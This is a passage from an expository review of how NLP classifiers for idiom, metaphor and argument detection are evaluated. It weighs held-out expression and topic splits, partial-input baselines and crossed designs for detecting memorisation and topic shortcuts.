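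### SemEval-2022: no examples or one of each

*SemEval-2022 Task 2* (Tayyar Madabushi, Gow-Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes a public competition based on unseen expressions. The expressions were mostly two-word compounds such as "old hat" and "guinea pig", in English, Portuguese and Galician. Each example had a target sentence, the sentences on either side of it, and the expression to judge. The test set had 2,342 examples.

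The competition had two settings with the same test data, so a difference in scores between them can't be due to harder sentences. In the zero-shot setting, the training data had 4,491 examples of 236 expressions, none of which appeared in the test data. The one-shot setting added one idiomatic and one literal example of each test expression, where both were available.

The best macro F1 was 0.8895 in the zero-shot setting and 0.9385 in the one-shot setting. Here macro F1 has its usual meaning, an average over the two labels. These are the scores for several teams and for the organisers' baseline, a multilingual version of BERT:

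| Team | Zero-shot | One-shot |
|---|---|---|
| clay | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| NER4ID | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| HIT | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| OCHADAI | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Baseline | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| kpfriends | 0.65 | 0.93 |

The baseline's gain of 0.21 overstates the value of the extra examples, because the organisers also changed its input from the neighbouring sentences in the zero-shot setting to the expression in the one-shot setting. The teams could also change their methods between settings.

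The zero-shot winner, clay, came fifth in the one-shot setting with a score of 0.90, and the one-shot winner, HIT, came fourth in the zero-shot setting. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they conclude that methods which succeed in one setting fail in the other. They compare the two settings to hearing an idiom for the first time, when it may just sound like an idiom, and recognising a familiar one. The most successful zero-shot teams generally used techniques that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely, while the best one-shot systems tended to be larger or to combine several models.

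The one-shot setting may also have rewarded lexical memorisation. A model that sees one idiomatic and one literal example of an expression has no usual label to memorise, but the additional training data had only 349 examples for 250 expressions, so about 150 of them must have had a single example. If the other use was missing because it never occurred in the data, a model could correctly label every test sentence containing the expression by memorising the label of that one example.

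Other cues work even on unseen expressions. The organisers counted proper names as literal, so a capital letter is strong evidence for the literal label. NER4ID added a step for recognising names and found that it helped a great deal. Its main method was to look for a mismatch between the meaning of the expression and that of its context, as earlier idiom researchers had done. It came third in the zero-shot setting, 0.12 behind the winner.

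An expression can also be new in form but familiar in meaning. *MultiCoPIE for cross lingual PIE disambiguation* (2025) trained classifiers on English idioms and tested them on other languages, but notes that some idioms have close English equivalents. The Italian *rompere il ghiaccio* and the Catalan *trencar el gel* both translate literally as "to break the ice" and have the same idiomatic meaning. A multilingual model may give them embeddings similar to those of the English phrase, so holding out the foreign wording doesn't fully hold out the expression.

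### Later benchmarks and large language models

Newer idiom benchmarks do not always test unseen expressions. For *IdiomX*, Sharara and Abi Akl (2026) collected more than 190,000 examples of over 12,000 idioms, with many of the examples written by a language model. For idiom detection, they split the data so that each part had a similar mix of labels, and they report no separate score for unseen idioms. RoBERTa reached 92.6% accuracy, but a simple classifier that only weighs which words appear in a sentence reached 86.5%. RoBERTa wrongly labelled "He kicked the bucket lightly to move it aside" as idiomatic. Sharara and Abi Akl attribute some of the remaining errors to memorised idioms.

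For large language models, "zero-shot" usually means that the prompt has no labelled examples, whether or not the expression appeared in the model's training data. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) uses the term this way in its tests of GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open models. *Stands to Reason* (2025) evaluated versions of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, on four idiom datasets, including the SemEval data. Reasoning helped only a little. The larger models consistently defined the expressions well, so being able to define an idiom was not enough to tell when a writer was using it idiomatically.

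Researchers can ensure that an expression is new by inventing it. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) describes a test in which the prompt defines "to wink at Pringles" as indulging briefly in something frivolous and gives an example sentence. GPT-4o then had to interpret the phrase in a different grammatical form: "I'm so stressed, I need to wink at a lot more than Pringles." This tests whether a model can apply a definition flexibly. The test is easier than the SemEval task in one respect, because the prompt gives the meaning.

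### Metaphorical verbs

The most detailed recent test of word memorisation uses metaphors. In "The committee absorbed the cost", the verb is metaphorical because a committee can't soak up money. In *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?*, Kurtyigit, Schulte im Walde and Fraser (2026) tested whether a classifier detects such uses from the context ("the cue") or from what it has memorised about the verb ("the word"). They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older model on which many metaphor detectors were still based, on a standard collection of English texts with each verb labelled literal or metaphorical.

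They removed every training example in which one of 30 chosen verbs was the target, 2,358 of 17,240 in total. The model's F1 on the standard test set fell only from 0.716 to 0.706, so the smaller training set did little harm to overall performance. They then tested the model on 20 sentences for each held-out verb and on 10 new sentences for each of 30 "exposed" verbs that had stayed in the training data. About half the sentences in each set were metaphorical.

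To separate the two sources of information, they also tested the model with the verb masked, and trained a simple classifier on the verb's embedding alone, before the model had added any context. In the table below, F1 is for the label *metaphorical*, and the accuracies are calculated from the published precision and recall:

| Input | F1, exposed | F1, held-out | Accuracy, exposed | Accuracy, held-out |
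|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 0.817 | 0.672 | 83.0% | 72.0% |
| Context only | 0.746 | 0.681 | 75.0% | 69.5% |
| Verb only | 0.689 | 0.551 | 63.0% | 53.5% |

The model scored an F1 of 0.672 on held-out verbs. Kurtyigit and colleagues give 0.500 for random guessing, but always answering "metaphorical" would score 0.667 on the same sentences, so F1 alone doesn't show that the model learned anything useful about these verbs. Its accuracy of 72% does, since always giving the same answer would be right only half the time. When the model labelled a held-out verb metaphorical, it was right 81% of the time, but it found only 57% of the metaphors.

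Memorised labels can't account for the model's success on exposed verbs either. Always predicting each exposed verb's more common label would give 69% accuracy, but the model reaches 83%. On held-out verbs, the model's F1 with only the context matches its F1 with the whole sentence, while with only the verb it does little better than chance. Kurtyigit and colleagues conclude that the model generalises mainly through context, and that having seen the verb helps further.

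Masking the verb removes only about half of the gap between exposed and held-out verbs. The F1 gap falls from 0.145 to 0.065, so about 45% of it remains, and the accuracy gap falls from 11 points to 5.5. They also argue that the gap largely disappears, which these scores don't support. The gap may persist because the model can sometimes guess a masked verb from its context, but the two sets of verbs also differ in ways that could make one harder than the other.

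The held-out set includes "go", "make", "put" and "hold", which are very common verbs with many meanings. The exposed set has some such verbs, including "take" and "come", but also "decide", "design" and "achieve". Kurtyigit and colleagues had fewer candidates for the exposed set, so they had to accept looser categories. Their "mostly metaphorical" verbs are 75% to 90% metaphorical in the held-out test set but 60% to 90% in the exposed set. They chose the verbs by a fixed ranking and ran the comparison once, whereas the idiom results were averaged over many random sets.

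Another difference may favour the held-out verbs. Their test sentences come from the original training data, while those for the exposed verbs come from the separate test data. Kurtyigit and colleagues removed only the training examples in which a held-out verb was the target, so a sentence with two verbs could stay in training with its other verb as the target. The model may therefore have seen some of the held-out verbs' test sentences during training.

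Chance could also plausibly explain the gap that remains after masking. The 95% interval for the 5.5-point difference in accuracy runs from about −1 to 12 points if every sentence is independent, and it is wider if errors cluster by verb. The data are compatible both with no remaining gap and with one as large as the original.

A comparison of the embeddings supports their claim better. For each test sentence, they found the ten training examples with the most similar embeddings and counted how many had the same label. The share was 79% for exposed verbs and 69% for held-out ones. With the verb masked, the shares were 64% and 62%, so here the gap did nearly vanish. But both figures are much closer to the 50% expected by chance, which leaves less room for a gap.

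The held-out verbs appeared many times in the ordinary text of RoBERTa's original training, so they were missing only from the metaphor training data. To test whether this earlier exposure explained the results, Kurtyigit and colleagues compared each verb's F1 with its frequency in large collections of text. The correlation was 0.42 for exposed verbs and −0.13 for held-out ones, and only the first was statistically significant. They infer that familiarity from the original training doesn't explain performance on held-out verbs.

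The check is too weak to settle this. With 30 verbs, a measured correlation of −0.13 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.24. Common verbs also tend to have more meanings, which could make them harder and cancel out any benefit from familiarity.

Kurtyigit and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish which parts of the context the model uses. It might use the fact that committees don't physically absorb things, or it might have learned that verbs in sentences about costs and inflation are usually metaphorical. Both cues remain available when the verb is new, so holding out verbs can't show which one the model uses.

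## Comparing the two splits on the same data

Holding out expressions removes each expression's usual label but leaves topic cues, and holding out topics does the reverse. Other cues disappear under both splits or survive both:

| Cue | New topic | New expression | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expression's usual label | available | removed | removed |
| The topic's usual label, and words that signal a label within the topic | removed | available | removed |
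| A memorised pairing of one topic with one expression | removed | removed | removed |
| Whether an expression fits its surroundings in general | available | available | available |

The comparison in the table relies on topics and expressions varying independently. If every "blow the whistle" sentence were about sport, holding out sport would also hold out the expression, and a lower score could come from losing either the topic cue or the expression cue.

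### How far topics and expressions overlap

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher checked for this overlap in their idiom data with a measure called normalised entropy. If a fraction *p*ᵢ of an expression's sentences falls in topic *i*, and there are *n* topics, the measure is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *n*,

where an empty topic adds nothing to the sum. With three topics, an expression found in only one of them has shares of (1, 0, 0) and scores 0. Shares of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) score 1, and shares of (1/2, 1/2, 0) score log 2 / log 3, or 0.63.

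Averaged over the ten sets of topics, the score was 0.85 for idiomatic sentences and 0.81 for literal ones, so both labels are spread fairly evenly across topics. The 53 expressions averaged only 0.39, with a few below 0.2 and one below 0.1. An expression whose sentences were spread evenly over three or four of the 25 topics would score about 0.39.

Holding out topics on this data therefore also holds out some expressions. Each probe trained on a single topic, so many of the expressions in the other topics must have been rare or absent in its training data. The published scores are not enough to tell how much of BERT's 0.09 drop in AUC on new topics comes from those unfamiliar expressions.

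The topic model probably created some of the overlap. It grouped whole sentences, including the expressions, and each expression has about 48 sentences on average. "Whistle" and "trumpet" must be among the most frequent nouns in the data, so one of the topics could be little more than the sentences that contain "whistle". Deleting the expressions before running the topic model would show how much of the overlap remains.

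Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher also calculated the score separately for each expression's literal sentences, which averaged 0.36, and its idiomatic ones, which averaged 0.41. They take this as support for their intuition that literal uses cluster in a topic while idiomatic uses range more widely. That is plausible, since the literal use of "see stars", for example, occurs mostly in texts about the night sky. But an expression has on average about 10 literal sentences and 38 idiomatic ones. Ten sentences can cover at most ten of the 25 topics, which caps the literal score at 0.72, so the smaller number of literal sentences could explain the whole difference in entropy. Small counts are a lesser problem for the comparison between expressions and labels. By a rough calculation, an expression's 48 sentences would still score around 0.75 if scattered at random, far above the observed 0.39.

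### Hiding part of the sentence

Boisson, Espinosa-Anke and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Construction Artifacts in Metaphor Identification Datasets*, combined an expression hold-out with partial-input baselines. They fine-tuned BERT on 23 datasets of idioms and metaphors, giving it either the whole sentence with the expression marked, the expression alone, or the sentence with the expression masked. For each type of input, they used both a random split and a lexical split by expression.

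One of the datasets, VNC, has 2,568 sentences with verb-noun idioms and is almost identical to the data in the topic-aware experiments. These are the macro F1 scores, in percent, for VNC and three others:

| Dataset and split | Whole sentence | Expression only | Expression masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNC, random | 93.9 | 90.0 | 79.1 |
| VNC, lexical | 76.6 | 63.3 | 69.1 |
| SE2013_ALL, random | 91.2 | 82.4 | 84.5 |
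| SE2013_ALL, lexical | 77.0 | 46.6 | 76.7 |
| SemEval-2022 idioms, random | 94.6 | 87.0 | 75.9 |
| SemEval-2022 idioms, lexical | 77.4 | 70.1 | 68.8 |
| VUAC_BO, random | 85.4 | 63.3 | 75.9 |
| VUAC_BO, lexical | 82.0 | 64.5 | 72.4 |

On VNC's random split, a model that sees only the expression is 93.5% accurate, compared with 78.5% for always answering "idiomatic". Its input is the phrase as it appears in the sentence, so it can use the grammatical form as well as the words. On new expressions its accuracy drops to 73.4%, below that of always answering "idiomatic". The masked model gets 81.8% there and the full model 84.3%, so BERT can reach most of its accuracy on unfamiliar idioms in this data from the surrounding words alone.

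The masked model's macro F1 also falls by 10 points under the lexical split, although it can't read the expression under either split. This is probably because sentences with the same expression resemble each other. A model can learn from "referee" and "half-time" that a masked phrase is literal, but it loses most of those examples when every "blow the whistle" sentence is removed from the training data. Holding out an expression, then, also partly holds out its topics.

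BERT's macro F1 fell by 17 points on new expressions and its AUC fell by 0.09 on new topics, but the two drops aren't comparable, so they aren't evidence that expressions matter more. The F1 scores come from a fine-tuned model that trained on most of the data, and the AUC scores come from a small probe that trained on a single topic.

On new expressions in the SE2013_ALL data, from a 2013 competition, the masked model scores 76.7, almost the same as the full model's 77.0. The surrounding words are enough to reach that score but, as with any partial-input baseline, this doesn't show that the full model ignores the expression. Giving the full model the partial input wouldn't settle whether it does, because, as *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out, its answer may change only because the input is unfamiliar. That objection applies to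 the masked-verb scores of Kurtyigit and colleagues, whose model was trained on complete sentences.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested more directly whether a model ignores part of its input. They took natural language inference examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, then rewrote the premise so that the right label changed. For the hypothesis that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert, moving the premise from a lush green field to the Sahara turned a contradiction into an entailment. A RoBERTa model trained on the ordinary data was right on 76% to 90% of the edited SNLI examples for five of the six kinds of label change, but on only 42% for changes from neutral to entailment. The model had learned to use the premise even though the hypothesis alone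 was often enough to predict the label.

For idioms, an equivalent test would keep the context and change the expression. "At the concert he blew his trumpet" is literal and "At the concert he stole the show" is idiomatic, so a model that ignored the expression would get one of them wrong. In the contrasting examples of Mi and colleagues, the expression and its grammatical form stay the same while the context changes, so a model can't infer the label from the expression or its form alone. They found that large language models struggled to use the context.

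The near-tie on SE2013_ALL also depends on the split. On the competition's own split, the full model scored 86.5 and the masked model 74.6. The expression-only model scored just 49.4, so knowing the expressions alone seems to have been no help there either. Evidently, an expression can add a good deal to the context even when it has no usual label.

On some data, the expression alone helps predict the label even when it did not appear in training. In the SemEval-2022 data, the expression-only model was right about 71% of the time on new expressions, where always giving the more common label would score 52%. Proper names, which the organisers counted as literal, may explain part of this. On another idiom dataset, a model given only the expression scored 87.5 on the lexical split, and one given the whole sentence scored 87.1.

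Memorisation can even make a random split harder than a lexical one. Two small datasets from psychology have two sentences for each expression, one literal and one metaphorical. If one sentence is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a model that has memorised the first sentence's label will get the second wrong. The expression-only models were right 44.5% and 42.9% of the time under the random split, below the 50% expected from guessing. They were right 50.0% of the time under the lexical split.

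### Does sampling from ordinary text help?

Boisson and colleagues blame these shortcuts on how researchers build their datasets, for example by starting from a fixed list of expressions or keeping only clear cases. They instead used the VU Amsterdam corpus, in which annotators had considered every word of ordinary documents. They took the metaphorical words from it, then found literal examples of the same words where possible, and otherwise of words with the same dictionary form or part of speech. This dataset is VUAC_BO in the table.

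Scores on VUAC_BO are much more stable. The full model loses only 3.4 points on new expressions and beats the better partial-input model by about 9.5 points on both splits. These results support matching literal to metaphorical examples, but they are weaker evidence that ordinary text solves the problem. On another sample from the same corpus, the expression-only model beat the full one on both splits. The full model's lead is also nearly as large on some purpose-built datasets, including one of adjective-noun pairs such as "dark age", where it is 9 to 10 points. Even in VUAC_BO, where the labels are almost evenly balanced, a model given only the context, without the expression, scores 72.4 on new expressions, so the context still contains a strong cue to the label, which could be topic.

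### A two-by-two design

To separate the effects of topic and expression, one can test the same classifier on all four combinations of seen and unseen. Here is an invented set of accuracies:

| | Seen expression | Unseen expression |
|---|---|---|
| Seen topic | 90% | 78% |
| Unseen topic | 82% | 72% |

A new topic costs 8 points when the expression is familiar and 6 when it is new, so the average topic gap is 7. A new expression costs 12 points on a familiar topic and 10 on a new one, for an average expression gap of 11. The interaction is the difference between the two topic gaps:

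(90 − 82) − (78 − 72) = 2.

Subtracting one expression gap from the other gives the same answer. Holding out topics and expressions separately would give three of the four scores, but not the 72%, which measures how well the classifier does without known topics or known expressions. If always giving the more common label scored 60%, the classifier would still beat it by 12 points using something other than known topics and expressions.

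The same score of 90% on familiar material can hide very different classifiers:

| Both seen | New topic | New expression | Both new | Topic gap | Expression gap | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 82 | 78 | 70 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| 90 | 90 | 75 | 75 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 90 | 88 | 88 | 66 | 12 | 12 | −20 |
| 90 | 72 | 72 | 70 | 10 | 10 | 16 |

In the first row, topic and expression contribute separately to performance, and holding out both lowers it by the sum of the two individual drops. The second classifier relies on known expressions but not on known topics, so holding out topics alone would not reveal the problem.

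A negative interaction, as in the third row, means that the classifier can use either cue when the other is missing. If the topic is new, it relies on the expression's usual label, and if the expression is new, it relies on the topic. The classifier therefore looks robust when only one of them is held out, losing only 2 points, but it loses 24 when both are held out.

The positive interaction in the last row would fit a classifier that has memorised combinations, such as a whistle in a sports report being literal. Changing either the expression or the topic breaks the combination. Real data contains such cues. In SNLI examples that Feng and colleagues list, the hypothesis that a child is crying is a contradiction when the premise mentions a camera, presumably because people smile for cameras, but an entailment with some other premises. "Crying" therefore determines the label only when paired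 with "camera".

An interaction also depends on how performance is measured. A fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% doubles the errors, while an equal 5-point fall from 70% to 65% raises them by a sixth. A small interaction in accuracy may therefore disappear or change sign on another measure.

### Crossed tests on real data

Neither Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher nor Boisson and colleagues tested all four combinations on idioms. The nearest equivalent in language is a test of authorship verification, the task of deciding whether two texts have the same author. Brad, Manolache and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Authorship Verification Experimental Setups*, used a large collection of fan fiction, in which each story belongs to a fandom such as Star Wars or Harry Potter. The fandom serves as the topic, and the author takes the place of the expression. They compared BERT with O2D2, the winner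 of a 2021 competition, using an overall score that averages AUC and three other measures:

| System | Both seen | New fandoms | New authors | Both new | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95.6 | 91.6 | 90.2 | 88.7 | 2.5 |
| O2D2 | 96.4 | 95.1 | 92.6 | 67.5 | −23.8 |

O2D2 does better than BERT when only the authors or only the fandoms are new, but far worse when both are. In this it resembles the classifier whose cues can substitute for each other, but the effect is smaller in AUC, which falls to 89.5 when both are new, for an interaction of only −5.2. O2D2 could still rank the pairs of texts fairly well, and much of the drop came from where it set the threshold between "same author" and "different authors".

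Brad and colleagues suspect O2D2's calibration step, because O2D2 scored 80.6 on the validation set, which is used for tuning. In this split the validation texts came from familiar fandoms, unlike the test texts. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016), in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, found a similar problem with word pairs. When the validation set shared words with the training set, tuning favoured memorisation, and performance on new words suffered. They therefore gave the training, validation and test sets separate vocabularies.

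Each column of the fan-fiction comparison has its own training and test data, so it isn't a clean two-by-two design. Holding out fandoms alone removed about 110,000 training pairs. The hardest split required newly sampled pairs, with nearly three times as many pairs by different authors in the same fandom. These changes may explain some of the differences between columns.

More recent work on detecting AI-written text also uses a crossed design. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) describes tests on new kinds of text, on new families of language models, and on all 70 combinations of ten kinds of text and seven model families.

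### The cost in data

Few sentences fall in the fourth cell, where both the topic and the expression are new. If a developer holds out a fifth of the topics and a fifth of the expressions, and the two are independent, that cell gets 4% of the sentences. The two cells with one new element get 16% each. The remaining 64% must supply both the training data and the test sentences for the cell where both elements are seen. Of the 2,566 idiom sentences, about 103 would fall in the fourth cell, and roughly 22 of those would be literal.

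Holding out larger groups gives a larger test set but leaves less training data. Pahikkala, Airola and colleagues (2014), in *Toward more realistic drug–target interaction predictions*, faced this tradeoff when predicting how strongly drugs bind to proteins. To test pairs in which both the drug and the protein were new, they divided the drugs into three groups and the proteins into three groups, which made nine blocks. Each block served in turn as the test set. They could train only on the four blocks that shared no drug or protein with it, so the other four went unused. On one dataset, the score, a measure related to AUC, was 88.3 when both the drug and the protein had appeared in training and 67.0 when both were new. The first model trained on 80% of the data and the second on about 44%, so novelty does not explain the whole drop.

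Shwartz and colleagues lost even more data. They started with 70,679 pairs of terms, such as "parrot" and "bird", and had only 28,295 left after discarding every pair whose terms fell on different sides of the split.

Training one classifier and testing it on all four cells avoids differences in training data, but the test sentences may still differ in difficulty. Testing the model before training can help check for this. *RankAlign* (2025) describes a method for making a language model's judgements of answers agree with its likelihood of producing them, and tests it on word pairs like those above. For Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, this training raised the correlation from 76.4 to 94.2 on a random split, from 81.8 to 92.3 when the category words were new, and from 75.9 to 93.3 when both words were new. The gains were therefore 17.8, 10.5 and 17.4 points. The test with new category words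 was easier before training, so the similar final scores hid a smaller gain, though scores this close to 100 also limit the possible gain.

With idioms, the overlap between topics and expressions makes the cells uneven. In the twelve invented sentences from the earlier grouped-split example, holding out music and "blow trumpet" leaves six sentences for training. Three test sentences have a new expression on a familiar topic, two have a familiar expression on a new topic, and one has both a new expression and a new topic. Holding out business and "see stars" instead leaves that last group empty, because no "see stars" sentence is about business.

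The real data would have many such gaps. With 53 expressions and 25 topics, there are 1,325 combinations for 2,566 sentences, an average of fewer than two sentences each, and most expressions appear in only a few topics. If an expression appears in only one topic, holding out that topic also removes the expression from the training data. The cell for familiar expressions on new topics would therefore contain only expressions that appear in more than one topic, and these may be easier or harder than the rest. A fair comparison would use only expressions with literal and idiomatic sentences in several topics, and rotate the held-out groups until every sentence had appeared in each cell.

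Which cell matters most depends on what the classifier will encounter. *SPRINT*, a paper on predicting protein interactions, reports Park and Marcotte's finding that nearly all the pairs in the usual test sets consisted of two proteins from the training data. In a large database of human protein pairs, only 19.2% were of that kind, while 49.2% had one new protein and 31.6% had two. If an idiom classifier with the accuracies in the first two-by-two table were tested on the same mix, its accuracy would be about 79% rather than the 90% a random split suggests. This assumes that new topics and new expressions are equally common among the cases with one new element.

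## Why a held-out test can miss a shortcut

Holding out a topic exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on that topic. It may still work, either because the same cue goes with the same label there or because the held-out topic shares so much content with the training topics that it is hardly new. The first problem is best studied in argument detection, and the second in authorship verification.

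### Eight controversial topics

An argument detector decides whether a sentence gives a reason for or against something. Its answer shouldn't depend on whether the sentence is about guns or school uniforms. Stab, Miller and Gurevych (2018) built a dataset to test this in *Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources Using Attention-based Neural Networks*. Waldis and colleagues later used the same dataset for their probes. Stab and colleagues chose eight topics at random from online lists of controversies and collected sentences from the top 50 web pages on each. Crowd workers labelled a sentence as an argument only if it offered evidence or reasoning. For example, a call to abolish federal wage standards takes a side on the minimum wage, but it doesn't count unless it gives a reason. About 44% of the sentences are arguments.

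A fifth of the sentences on each topic were held out for testing. One classifier was trained on the rest of that topic and another on the other seven topics, and both were tested on the same held-out sentences. If the second classifier scores lower, harder test sentences can't be the reason. A shortage of training data can't be the reason either, since the second classifier had about seven times as much.

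Averaged over four neural networks, macro F1 fell from 0.73 on familiar topics to 0.62 on new ones. For the label *argument*, recall fell from 0.80 to 0.44, but precision rose from 0.68 to 0.74. Stab and colleagues take the higher precision as a sign that the networks learned properties that arguments share across topics. They may be right, but precision also tends to rise when a classifier labels fewer sentences as arguments, because the ones it still labels are the clearest cases. Their best network labelled 2,662 test sentences as arguments when the topics were familiar and only 1,515 when they were new.

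Individual words carry over to some extent. A simple classifier that only weighs which words appear scored 0.595 on new topics, about the same as the simplest neural network (0.592). Some of those words, such as "because", may be legitimate signs of an argument. But the labelling rule also makes mentioning the topic a useful cue. Sentences irrelevant to the topic count as non-arguments, so a sentence that mentions the main subject is probably more likely to be an argument than one from the same web pages that doesn't. This would be true of every topic, so the cue would still work on held-out topics.

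The errors only partly fit this explanation. Of 100 sentences that the best network wrongly labelled as arguments, 58 were on topic but gave only background or an unsupported opinion, a mistake that relying on the cue would produce. The other 42 were off topic, so the network can't have been simply detecting the topic.

### A small gap and a large shortcut

Fine-tuned BERT models did much better on new topics. In *Spurious Correlations in Cross-Topic Argument Mining*, Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and Søgaard (2021) trained BERT on seven of the eight topics at a time, with three labels (for, against and no argument). Its macro F1 on the eighth topic was 0.642, compared with 0.665 for a version that had also trained on that topic. On its own, the gap of 0.023 suggests that BERT hardly depended on having seen the topic.

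They then used LIME to estimate how much each word contributes to a prediction. LIME repeatedly deletes random words from a sentence, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a linear model that gives each word a weight. For each held-out topic, they added up every word's weights and sorted the 20 highest-ranked words into argument words such as "if", topic words, stance words such as "uncomfortable", and others. The list for gun control included "guns", "criminals" and "background" but no argument words.

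Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues report that 62.5% of the top words were topic words, but in their published lists only 53 of about 160 words, or a third, are topic words. The share rises to about half without words such as "the" and "is". Adding up weights also favours frequent words, and "gun" is bound to be frequent in sentences about gun control. After a correction for frequency, the lists still had many topic words for every topic except cloning, while argument words nearly disappeared. BERT therefore used topic words on topics it hadn't trained on, but the lists don't establish that it relied mostly on them.

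Taking the words away is a better test. They trained BERT again with every noun, verb and adjective hidden, except for 67 that occur in all eight topics, such as "cause" and "money". They then tested both versions on two other datasets, one with Wikipedia sentences on 50 topics and one with online debates about vaccination. These are the macro F1 scores, with three labels in the first column and two in the others:

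| Words available | New topic, same dataset | Wikipedia | Vaccination debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 0.642 | 0.656 | 0.504 |
| Most content words hidden | 0.501 | 0.670 | 0.569 |

The version that could see the hidden words scored 0.14 higher on a new topic from the same dataset, but lower on the other two datasets. The Wikipedia difference is too small to be strong evidence. The vaccination difference is more convincing, although both versions did badly there compared with a model that had also trained on vaccination debates, which reached 0.856.

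Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues think that topic words carry over between closely related topics. Gun control and the death penalty both involve crime, so a classifier trained on one can use some of the words it learned there on the other. The overlap seems limited to small clusters of the eight topics. Among each topic's 200 highest-ranked content words, only "cost" appeared in as many as four topics. But when a classifier trains on seven topics, the shortcut can still work on the eighth if just one of the seven is closely related to it.

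Similarity between held-out and training topics might explain why the gap between scores on familiar and new topics varies so much between studies. Waldis and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the same sentences and labels as Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues, and its macro F1 on familiar topics was similar, at 67.2% compared with 66.5%. On new topics it was only 56.6%, a gap of 10.6 points, compared with 2.3 for Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues. Waldis and colleagues used separate topics for training, tuning and testing, which left at most six for training. This makes a held-out topic less likely to closely resemble a training topic, though the two studies also differ in the amount of training data and other settings. Averaged over the five models Waldis and colleagues fine-tuned, the gap was 10.0 points, nearly as large as the 11.0 points they found with probes.

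Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues recommend testing on more distant topics, or training on one topic at a time and reporting the worst score over all pairs of training and test topics. Topic-aware probing already trains on one topic at a time, but Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher averaged the scores over the test topics. A few test topics similar to the training topic can make that average look good, whereas the worst score shows how the model performs without such similarity.

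### Testing on other datasets

Researchers can also get more distant test data by using other people's datasets. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, reviewed 52 argument datasets and selected 17, including the one with eight topics. They took 850 arguments and 850 non-arguments from each. Their four models were BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and WRAP, which has extra training meant to help it recognise arguments on any topic. They fine-tuned each model on one dataset at a time and tested it on all 17.

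The best macro F1 on a dataset's own test set averaged 0.79. When models were tested on other datasets, 97% of the scores were below 0.79, 62% were below 0.65, and 8% were below 0.5, which is roughly chance. The 97% figure somewhat exaggerates the failure, because on eight of the datasets even the best model trained on that dataset scores below 0.79. A model trained elsewhere could match that score and still be counted in the 97%.

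To find out what the models were using, Feger and colleagues deleted the function words, discourse markers and punctuation from every sentence, about half of its content. "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". What remains is mostly subject matter. The table below gives the average macro F1 before and after the deletion. The columns for one training dataset cover all 289 combinations of training and test data, and the columns for 16 cover models that trained on every dataset except the one in the test:

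| Model | One training dataset, intact | One training dataset, words deleted | 16 training datasets, intact | 16 training datasets, words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRAP | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| BERT | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| DistilBERT | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

With one training dataset, the scores of three of the four models barely fall, and Feger and colleagues infer that those models had not learned how arguments are built. But a model that averages 0.57 on balanced data is only slightly better than guessing, so its score could not fall much. The scores on the datasets' own test sets are more informative. After the deletion, BERT still averaged 0.71 on them, compared with 0.79 for the best model on intact sentences, so content words alone are enough to achieve most of the usual benchmark score.

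One dataset confirms that the deletion can remove a real signal. Its sentences were labelled as arguments if they contained one of five markers, such as "so", "if" or "but". The best score fell from 0.96 to 0.59 when the markers were removed.

It is less clear that ordinary arguments depend on their function words. A sentence reporting that a study linked minimum-wage work to poor health still reads as evidence when reduced to "study linked minimum wage work poor health". A model that scores well on such fragments may be recognising evidence, not just the topic.

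Training on 16 datasets raised every model's average, but removing function words then lowered the scores of BERT and RoBERTa by 0.03, slightly more than with one training dataset. This is consistent with a cue tied to one dataset's subject matter becoming less useful when the training data is mixed. But the differences are small, and WRAP, which lost the most with one training dataset, lost slightly less with 16.

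### What counts as an argument

Low scores on other datasets could also arise because researchers define "argument" differently. Eleven of the 17 datasets have labels for claims, but some of their makers treat a claim as a conclusion and others as a stance. In another dataset, a sentence that compares two products or programming languages counts as an argument. The call to abolish wage standards is not an argument in the data of Stab and colleagues, but it could well be a claim elsewhere. A model that learned one definition perfectly would get many answers wrong under another, even if it used no shortcut.

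Feger and colleagues accept that differing definitions are part of the problem. They point to an imbalance in the errors. Half of the test sentences were arguments, and on average the models recognised 56% of these, compared with 74% of the non-arguments.

A topic shortcut would also produce that imbalance, because a classifier that relies on familiar topic words will miss arguments that don't contain them. The networks of Stab and colleagues also missed many more arguments on new topics, even though the definition was the same throughout. A more direct way to separate the two explanations would be to have the same annotators relabel a few hundred sentences from every dataset under one definition. If the models' scores then rose to near their benchmark level, that would suggest the differing definitions had caused most of the drop.

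The rival explanation, mismatched definitions, is weaker for the experiment with hidden content words. Both versions of BERT were tested against the same vaccination labels, so the mismatch should have hurt both, yet the version with fewer words did better. The smaller vocabulary may still have happened to suit the looser definition in the vaccination data, which counts any opinionated statement about vaccination as a claim.

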